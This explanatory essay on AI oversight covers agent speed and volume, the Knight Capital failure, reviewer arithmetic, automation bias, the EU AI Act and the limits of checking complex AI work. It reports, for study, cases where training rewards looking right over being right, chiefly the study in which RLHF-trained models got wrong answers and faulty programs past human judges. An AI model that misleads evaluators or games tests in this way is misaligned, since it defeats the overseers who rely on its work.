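# AI capability beyond human oversight: how the risk differs from misuse, and the case for early safeguards

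## What human oversight of AI means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, understand what it does, and can correct or stop it in time. The idea is older than modern AI. Pilots monitor autopilots, and operators monitor the automatic controls of nuclear plants. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including some used in courts and schools. The rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

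An AI system is harder or easier to oversee depending on what it does. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice reads the answer and decides whether to follow it, so nothing happens until a person acts. Developers now also sell systems that act by themselves.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human input between steps. At its centre is a model, a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and produces text, including commands to other programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or a store of notes that serves as memory (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Engineers call this software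 scaffolding.

A user gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, such as "pay last month's invoices". The model chooses a first action, perhaps searching the folder where the invoices should be. A tool runs the search and returns the result, which may be a list of files or an error message, to the model as new input. The model uses that result to choose the next action, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the agent reaches a preset limit. Nobody has to read anything between the first instruction and the last payment. Later steps build on earlier ones, so if the agent misreads an amount at the third step, the error may still affect the fortieth.

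A small case shows how this changes the overseer's task. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting prices to make a profit. As Gardhouse and colleagues retell it, the agent found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked for them. By the end of the month the business had lost money. Better models, and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, improved the results at Anthropic. The same set-up then lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. A supervisor who looked at any single discount would have found little to object to, because the loss came from the sequence of decisions.

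Agents have improved much since then. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of the company's two- to four-hour research assignments without human intervention, twice the share in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They still often needed close supervision because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to fix.

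Since an agent is software, its operator can also run many copies at once. In one common arrangement, a lead agent splits a task among other agents, which work in parallel. Bengio and colleagues point out that errors can pass from one agent to the next, and that agents that share a model may all fail in the same way. Ten human clerks would seldom all make the same mistake at once. Evidence of such agent failures outside the laboratory was still limited when Bengio and colleagues wrote.

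### Where the overseer stands

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring a system and intervening when its behaviour calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, an employee who notices a strange payment is exercising it only if someone gave her the job of looking. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

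One example is a hospital where an AI tool checks brain scans for bleeding, highlights suspect areas and gives a probability for each scan. The hospital can place its overseer at three points.

Human oversight can require a person to approve each action. A radiology tool's finding, for example, would have no effect until a radiologist confirmed it, and an invoice-paying agent might need approval before each payment. This is usually called having a "human in the loop". In principle it is the strictest arrangement, since nothing happens without consent. It is also the slowest, and it loses much of what makes an agent useful. People may also approve actions without checking them properly. They tend to trust automated systems too readily, which is known as automation bias, and someone who approves two hundred requests a day may well stop reading them.

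A second possibility is to let the system act while a person watches and can stop it. The tool might move patients with suspected bleeds to the front of the queue by itself, with a clinician at a screen who can overrule it. This keeps most of the speed, but it works only when a person can notice harm developing and respond in time to prevent it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out this weakness in 1960.

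The hospital can also review cases afterwards, with a senior radiologist auditing past diagnoses and a safety officer checking whether the tool's accuracy has drifted. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. It can reveal patterns that no single case would, such as worse results for one group of patients, but it comes too late to help a patient whose bleed the tool missed three weeks ago. Because later review protects only future patients, on its own it suits mistakes that are small or reversible.

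Most organisations that take oversight seriously will want more than one of these, and Gaube and colleagues argue for several layers. An agent might need approval for large payments, make small ones under observation, and keep a record that an auditor reads each month. The difficult choice is which actions belong in which layer, which depends on how fast an action takes effect and whether anyone can undo it.

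### What an overseer needs

Whatever the overseer's role, oversight works only if she has information, time, competence, and the authority and means to intervene. If the hospital's tool misses a bleed and marks the scan "clear", the radiologist responsible for catching such errors needs all of these to correct the result.

If the specialist's screen shows only the word "clear", without the brain scan itself, she cannot tell that the software has missed a bleed. If she has only five seconds to look at the scan, she will probably miss the bleed too. Even an hour would not help a doctor who has never learned to read brain scans. And if the specialist does see the bleed in time, she still cannot correct the record if the software sends its report automatically and only the supplier can change an entry. In each of these cases, the hospital could truthfully say that a human had overseen the tool.

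More of one condition does not make up for the lack of another. Extra time, for example, does not help a radiologist who is not allowed to overrule the machine. Gaube and colleagues consider this lack of authority especially serious because it makes a person responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so, and gives everyone else the illusion that somebody is in control.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) also names four conditions, but divides them differently. "Causal power" means that some available action would avert the risk, and it corresponds roughly to authority and means. "Epistemic access" means that the overseer knows the risk is imminent and knows which action would help, which takes both information and competence. The paper does not list time separately, though an overseer who learns of a danger too late would still fail its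 test. Time should be a separate condition for AI agents because speed is one of the things that set them apart from earlier software.

Their other two conditions concern the overseer's state of mind. "Self-control" means that she is in charge of her own actions, and "fitting intentions" means that she wants to reduce the risk. A radiologist at the end of a night shift, or one whose bonus depends on how many scans she clears, may have everything she needs and still let an error through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) addresses this problem by treating oversight as a job that has to be designed. Designers cannot rule out bad intentions, but they can make the work satisfying enough that people are more likely to want to do it well.

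Even an alert and willing overseer needs information, time, competence and authority, though these do not guarantee good oversight. AI agents make all four harder to secure. They can produce more records than anyone can read, act before the overseer next checks the screen, and do work that she could not have done herself. The authority to stop an agent also helps only if the stop command reaches every copy of it.

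### The oversight gap and the risks around it

The oversight gap is the difference between what an AI system can do and what its supervisors can notice, understand and stop before the effects become permanent. Because the gap depends on both the system and the people around it, it can widen while the AI stays the same, as when a hospital halves its reviewing staff. It can also narrow without any improvement in the people, if they restrict what the system may do. Whether the effects can be reversed matters a great deal. An agent that rapidly misfiles documents is a nuisance if one command restores them, but deleting the only copies is much more serious.

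A gap between what an AI system can do and what people can oversee leads to harm only when other factors are present. If the system does what people want, they may never notice that they could not have stopped it. Three terms help distinguish the possible cases.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster has an agent write and send scam messages. Misalignment is a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Loss of control occurs when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned, but the researchers could still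 switch it off, so they had not lost control.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes. Malicious use covers deliberate harm, including cyberattacks, fraud and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions are failures of a system to work as its developer or user intended. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, such as effects on jobs or on people's ability to think for themselves. (The EU's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a different meaning, closer to large-scale harm from the most capable models.) Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability such as invented facts and faulty code.

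That placement implies that the danger can arise without anyone intending harm. The categories overlap somewhat, though. Bengio and colleagues allow that someone might deliberately direct a system to undermine human control. They also set aside a slower, "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back, and cover part of it under systemic risks. They found that experts disagreed widely about severe loss of control, with some calling it implausible and others considering human extinction a possible outcome. From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for such a loss of control.

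Those capabilities have grown quickly since. Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, but could not carry out independent multi-day projects. Agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that it should complete at a given success rate, such as half of all attempts. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's latest update puts the time horizon of recent models at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal adds that the models still fall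 short of people where the work calls for judgement. The number of agents working together has also grown. In September 2026 a group of about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, some 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) records 2.7 million messages between the agents. Someone who read one message every ten seconds, day and night, would need about ten months to read them all. OpenAI states that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, but people can hardly have read every message. Its staff steered whole groups of agents, giving them different versions of the problem and passing the most useful ideas from one group to another.

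Nobody in that project meant any harm, and none is known to have resulted. But the project raises the question of whether agents that their supervisors cannot keep up with would be dangerous even if every criminal and hostile government stopped using AI. If so, developers and governments have to decide whether to build safeguards before serious harm occurs, when they may well build the wrong ones, or to wait for firmer evidence, which could arrive too late.

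## When AI acts faster than people can supervise

The worry that people may be too slow to control their own machines predates AI agents. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised it at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959. He had modest machines in mind. The best of them played checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them.

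### Wiener's argument from speed

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, did not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Within a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people.
2. People may therefore understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished.
3. The power to stop a machine is useless to someone who lacks the information to know when to use it.
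4. So if a machine acts too quickly and too irrevocably for people to step in, they must be sure before they start it that its purpose is the one they want.

The second step does not require a machine that is cleverer than its makers. Wiener granted that people can, in principle, eventually understand any machine they build, but that understanding may come after the damage is done. Similarly, a driver can see that the car is heading for a wall and still be unable to stop in time.

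Wiener illustrated the third step with a medical condition, locomotor ataxia. A patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand up because he gets no signals from his limbs about where they are. Wiener thought this loss could be as disabling as paralysis. An overseer who has a working stop button but doesn't know what the machine is doing is in much the same position.

In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and it makes bottles until he is bankrupt, with a huge stock that he cannot sell. He could have switched it off at any time, but he learned too late that he should have done so six months earlier. The factory is slow by the standards of modern software, but it still ruins him because the bottles pile up faster than he finds out that nobody wants them.

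Speed matters in Wiener's argument because it takes away the chance to correct a purpose that is slightly wrong, and his examples suggest that purposes usually are. A fast machine with the right purpose would not need to be switched off, so the argument does not show that speed itself causes harm. Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program, soon objected that machines only carry out their programmers' intentions, but Wiener's bottle factory goes wrong while doing exactly what its owner told it to do.

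Wiener's conclusion applies only to action that is both fast and irrevocable. People who doubt that they can state a machine's purpose correctly can instead slow the machine down, make its effects reversible, or get better information sooner.

### The timing condition

Wiener's reasoning comes down to a comparison of times. By watching a system and stepping in, people can prevent a harm only if:

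time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Both sides are measured from the moment something first goes wrong. The time to notice depends on what the overseer's screen shows and whether anyone is looking at it. The time to understand covers working out what is happening and what would help. The time to act includes getting permission, finding the right command and waiting for it to take effect. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) adopt a definition of control that requires people to be able to make informed choices about a system "within adequate timeframes".

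A faster AI system usually leaves people less time to act before harm becomes irreversible. People can also need longer to understand what it did, because it does more in a minute and so leaves more to read.

Overseers take longest to act when they do not control everything that has to stop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls cover. A retailer could switch off its own purchasing agent at once, but it would have to ask the supplier to switch off the selling agent.

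### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, people failed to intervene in time when a trading program that followed fixed rules went wrong at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, reconstructed the morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

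Knight had written new code for the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order happened to switch it on. The routine had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without testing the routine afterward, so it no longer stopped when an order was filled.

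Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders set off millions of orders to the exchanges and 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had also sold about $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Senior staff at Knight quickly noticed an unusually large position building up in one account when the market opened. They took much longer to understand it, because that account collected trades from several sources and the monitoring screen lagged when volumes were high. The response went worst. Knight had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, so its engineers tried to repair it while it traded. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old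 routine on those as well.

The account had a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they exceeded it within the first second. Nobody watching a screen could have enforced that limit, and the screen did not display it. Software could have blocked further orders, and the SEC faulted Knight for never linking the limit to any such control. An automatic limit works at this speed because nobody has to understand the fault first. A standing instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards has a similar advantage, though it will cause some needless stops.

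A sceptic can blame what happened that morning on poor controls rather than speed. From 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. That should have been enough time to find a server without the new code, but nobody had designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. A federal rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

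Bad management seems to explain only part of Knight Capital's near-collapse, and speed mattered too. Slower firms make the same kinds of mistake, but they have longer to find them. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The case is limited evidence about AI systems that adapt as they go, but it shows that a fast program with a flaw can nearly destroy a company without anyone inside or outside it intending harm.

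### When there are too many actions to review

Knight's program did one thing very fast. A company can have similar trouble with agents that each work at an ordinary pace if it runs enough of them. The following figures are hypothetical.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes 60 consequential actions an hour, such as making a payment or changing a customer's record. That makes 60,000 actions an hour. If a person needs two minutes to review each one, the company needs 2,000 reviewers working at once. To review actions around the clock, it would have to employ about 8,400 people on 40-hour weeks.

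Reviewing a random 1% of the actions instead would take only 20 reviewers. But if one action in 10,000 is harmful, or six an hour, the sample will include a harmful action only about once every 17 hours. In that time, about 99 others will go unreviewed.

Or the company could let an automated filter, quite possibly another AI model, choose which actions people review. If the filter flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, it sends reviewers about 605 actions an hour. That again takes about 20 people, but now they see most of the harmful actions.

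| Arrangement | Actions reviewed per hour | Reviewers needed at any moment | Harmful actions seen per hour, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 60,000 | 2,000 | 6 |
| Random 1% sample | 600 | 20 | 0.06 |
| Automated filter | about 605 | about 20 | 5.4 |

For the same wages, reviewers see 90 times as many harmful actions with the filter as with the random sample, so most companies in this position would want one. But the company's safety then depends on the filter. If the agents begin to make a kind of mistake that the filter does not detect, and its catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, the reviewers' queue shrinks only from about 605 actions an hour to about 603. The reviewers find three harmful actions an hour instead of five or six, which looks as if the agents are causing less harm.

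The company could check the filter by also sampling the actions it lets through. At the original catch rate, though, another 20 people working day and night would find about one missed harmful action a week, so they would need many weeks to tell a filter that catches 90% from one that catches 80%.

Random sampling is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors question AI companies' staff about research that AI helped produce, to check whether the people responsible understand it. If they fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand one piece in twenty, a 99% chance takes 90 audits. By the same arithmetic, catching a fault that occurs in one action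 out of 10,000 would take about 46,000 reviews.

Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They found that code output in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

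Automated help does not always reduce people's workload. After software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub adopted an AI reviewer, their maintainers' workload rose by about 14% on one measure, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Human contributors also submitted substantially more changes in the first month, which may partly explain the increase.

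### What supervising does to people

The illustration has so far left out whether reviewers would recognise a harmful action when they saw one. Harmful actions would be so rare that reviewers would find it hard to stay alert for them. With the filter, fewer than one flagged action in a hundred is harmful, so a reviewer working at full speed would see a harmful action about every four hours, compared with about every two months of full-time work with the random sample.

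In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to take over when the automation fails. But an operator who no longer does the task herself loses the skill and her sense of what is going on, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents are repeating this pattern, and gather research on how it happens.

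Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems. It is stronger when people see a system's answer before forming their own. Experience gives only limited protection. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers who supervised coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They also assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

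Many AI agents ask permission before they act, usually from a user who is trying to get her own work done. She has to judge whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to, often many times an hour. After enough requests, people develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Loss of skill is slower and harder to see. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments, published by Shen and Tamkin in 2026, on programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, which are the skills that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. On average, using AI did not make them significantly faster.

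Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor oversight could make later oversight harder. Developers often use people's approval as a signal when they train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and gloss over the awkward parts. This risk is less well established than the effects on individual people.

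The evidence for those effects is uneven. Researchers have studied automation bias for decades, in several kinds of work. The evidence for the stronger claim, that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them, comes more from programmers' accounts of their own experience and from studies of related activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

People may also learn to supervise agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise an action partway through carrying out a plan. That is a good reason to think agents are harder to supervise, but people may still be able to learn to do it.

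### What happened at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

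The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. They then compared that change with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same, to avoid mistaking the effect of, for example, a busy season for an effect of AI. The exact size of AI's effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

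The company achieved its doubling in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the typical request became longer. More people were also contributing, so the total number of requests roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

Human reviewers did not keep up. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though people had a roughly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and gave the other reviews less.

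The quality of the code did not fall on the available measures. The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) fell slightly overall, and fixes made soon after a change stayed flat. This counts against any simple claim that less human review leads to more harm. Much of the earlier review may have added little, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch.

He and colleagues treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reverts do not capture hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change, and fewer people were looking. Still, customers tend to notice serious faults whether or not a colleague reviewed the code, so a large rise in those faults would probably have shown up in the reverts.

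Software is also a relatively safe place to cut human review, because engineers can often undo a bad change soon after they find it, well before the harm becomes irreversible. A company that cut human review of outgoing payments by the same amount would take a greater risk, because the money may be gone before anyone looks.

### Laws that rely on a human overseer

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that lawmakers were relying on human oversight without asking whether people could provide it, and the research he reviewed suggested that people mostly could not.

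Green thought such rules could do active harm. An agency can more easily justify a faulty system if it promises that a person will check the results. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who failed to catch it. He wanted to reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopted a system, to produce evidence that its overseers could do the job and to submit that evidence to public review.

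Some of this criticism applies to the EU's AI Act. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the Act requires that the overseers of a high-risk system be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and override or reverse them. Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, but a legal duty does not give a tired reviewer the means to do so. Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 does not specify well how much the overseer must understand.

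In the Act's defence, Gaube and colleagues say Article 14 is meant to address the risks that remain after technical safeguards. An overseer who catches only some of the remaining errors is still useful, as long as nobody has weakened the other safeguards expecting her to catch them all. But they also take seriously Green's point that people may be unable to do some kinds of oversight. A law that requires oversight in those cases produces paperwork rather than actual supervision.

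Nobody can yet say how Article 14 will work in practice. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, which would normally include the hospital's brain-scan tool.

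The delay is partly due to late technical standards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Outside the public sector, systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt from the rules unless their makers significantly change the design. Writing software is not among the high-risk uses that Legal 500 lists, so Article 14 would probably not have protected human review at the company that He and colleagues studied.

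### How people can regain some control

Much of this evidence concerns poorly arranged supervision, which organisations can improve. Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen ideas for doing so, many from older research on automation.

Some safeguards change what the overseer sees and when. An interface can have the overseer record her own judgement before it shows her the agent's, so that the agent's answer influences her less. It can also let the agent finish a whole unit of work, then show all the changes together. A supervisor of Anthropic's vending-machine agent who saw a week's discounts on one page would have had a better chance of spotting the problem than one who approved them one at a time. Software can check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether an invoice adds up.

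Other measures protect the overseer's alertness and skill. Employers can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They can also plant known errors among the actions awaiting review. A reviewer who misses one may need rest or more training. In the illustration above, planted errors would also test the filter much faster than random sampling, but only for the kinds of error someone had thought to plant.

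Accountability also seems to help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and showed less automation bias. Employers should apply this carefully, because an overseer who is accountable but lacks the time or authority to intervene will mostly learn to protect herself.

A company can address the timing condition directly by slowing some of the agent's actions. It can hold each large payment for a day, keep deleted files for a month, or cap what the agent may spend in an hour, while the agent does everything else at full speed. If only one in fifty of the 60,000 hourly actions in the illustration could do serious harm, the company would need 40 reviewers to approve those actions, instead of 2,000 to approve every action. But it would have to know in advance which actions could do serious harm, and an agent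 might still cause harm through a series of small steps that each look safe.

The people these measures burden do not always see the benefit. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. An employer who bought agents for their speed may not want to give up much of that speed. Towards the end of the period that He and colleagues studied, the company was moving away from such measures and had begun to send changes through AI review and automatic approval.

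Better interfaces and slower steps also help only if a rested reviewer with enough time could tell a harmful action from a harmless one. She usually can when the action is a payment or a file deletion, but even an expert might still be unsure about a long program or a new scientific result after a week of careful reading.

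## When AI's work is too complex for people to check

People may be unable to check an AI system's work even when the system is slow. Suppose an agent spends a month designing a battery and hands over a single 300-page plan. If the engineer who has to approve it can take as long as she likes and still cannot tell whether it is sound, slowing the agent down would not help, and neither would hiring more engineers like her.

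In practice, work is too complex to check when nobody available could judge it in the time the organisation would allow. This is true even if people could eventually understand it, as Wiener thought they could with any machine they built. A reviewer who can't judge a chemistry plan could in principle study chemistry for ten years and then come back to it, but the organisation wouldn't wait that long.

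### The argument from complexity

People who worry about this reason roughly as follows.

1. To supervise an AI system, people have to judge whether its results are good.
2. Some results are beyond their judgement, so they can tell only whether those results look good.
3. Developers use people's judgements to train AI systems, and customers use their own to choose between them.
4. So where work is too complex to judge, AI systems earn rewards for looking good, and can get better at that without getting better at the work.

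An AI system can learn to produce work that looks better than it is without any wish to deceive. If a school marked essays by length, its pupils would write long essays, and few would think of it as cheating. But this argument doesn't establish how large the gap between apparent and actual quality will be, since on many tasks the easiest way to make work look right is to get it right.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, think AI is already advancing faster than people's understanding of it. Their June 2026 editorial in the journal *Science*, summarised by Liu (2026) in *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*, describes three trends. AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems, in what Horvitz and West call "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding" (quoted by TechRadar). AI systems also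 communicate more with one another, and may drift away from human language and reasoning as a result. And they learn about people from vast records of conversation, faster than people learn about AI. Horvitz and West fear that AI output may come to fit what people expect instead of what is true.

The editorial offers informed opinion rather than measurements, and its remedies are modest. Horvitz and West think even partial understanding is useful if it reveals a risk early, and they want AI systems that contribute to their own development to also produce explanations. Explanations would help, but they are also AI work that somebody has to judge.

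### Checking is often easier than producing

The usual reply is that a supervisor does not need to be able to do the work to check it. For example, a safe's combination may take days to find but only seconds to test.

The Jacobian conjecture, a famous mathematical problem, shows how far this can go. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length by adding and multiplying. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can always be undone close to any given point. The conjecture, as stated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on Terence Tao's blog What's new, was that another polynomial map could undo any such map everywhere at once.

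On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. A person can check such a map by calculating its Jacobian determinant and confirming that two different starting points lead to the same place, since no reverse map could send that place back to both. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that others published computer checks on the day of the announcement, and adds another.

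People could confirm the answer without understanding where it came from. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which terms appear in the map, but they could not explain the coefficients. Similarly, Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes grandmasters who study with chess engines whose moves they cannot fully follow, and who trust the engines because the engines win. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without fully knowing how it works.

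These cases considerably weaken the argument from complexity. Horvitz and West describe a loss of insight into how AI reaches its results, but this matters much less if people can test the results. However, each of these cases has a test that people trust. A chess engine either wins or loses, and the worst a bad move can do is lose the game. Metformin went through animal studies and clinical trials.

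### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematicians can now hand much of the checking to a computer. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows. The proof can be far too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's recent Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem takes up 13 million lines, according to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). A supervisor can leave nearly all of them to the program and read only the statement of the theorem, which fits on one line, and the definitions it relies on.

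Somebody does have to read that line, though, because the program checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement but cannot tell whether that statement is the one people meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a textbook theorem, which says roughly that a continuous curve over a suitable stretch of ground has a highest point. One plausible-looking Lean version omits the requirement that the stretch contain any points, which makes the statement false. Another puts two phrases in the wrong order, so it states only that for every point there is some point at least as high. That is true of any curve, since every point is as high as itself. A computer would accept a proof of this version, but the proof would not establish the theorem.

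*The Faithfulness Gap* describes a pilot study in which 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning in some way. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* recounts a worse case, an AI-translated textbook in which one critic found no accurately translated statements. Lean experts spotted these mistakes quickly, which suggests that people can check such translations. They may have to keep doing so, because the same paper argues mathematically that no AI translator can always determine when it should refuse to translate.

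### Work that has no complete standard

Programmers can also prove that software is correct, but only relative to a specification, a precise description of what the program should do. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers formally verified. They had to revise the specification many times before it matched what they wanted. A mistake in a specification can be as dangerous as a bug, because a program proven to meet the specification will reproduce the mistake.

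A complete security specification for a large program would have to rule out every way of breaking in, including ways nobody has thought of yet. A tester can show that the program is insecure by breaking in, but if she fails, she has shown only that her own methods did not work.

A research plan is even harder to check. A reviewer can check the budget and the statistics, but usually not whether the central idea will work, because that is what the research is meant to find out. Advice on pension reform, for example, is hard to judge because the results may take twenty years to appear, nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy, and people disagree about what a good result would be.

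Even when work is this complex, checking it is easier than producing it in one respect, because people can often confirm a specific flaw quickly once somebody points it out. Confirming that no flaws remain is harder, and a supervisor who approves a plan needs some assurance of that too.

### When training rewards what looks right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on people's approval makes a model's work better or only more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model until its answers score highly.

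Wen and colleagues used small models of the time on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs, and a simple test-based score replaced the reward model. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, giving them the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. None of the judges knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

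Training the model made people approve its outputs more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 for programs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% before training to 65% afterwards. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model's programs were more tangled and harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the few simple tests that the students wrote.

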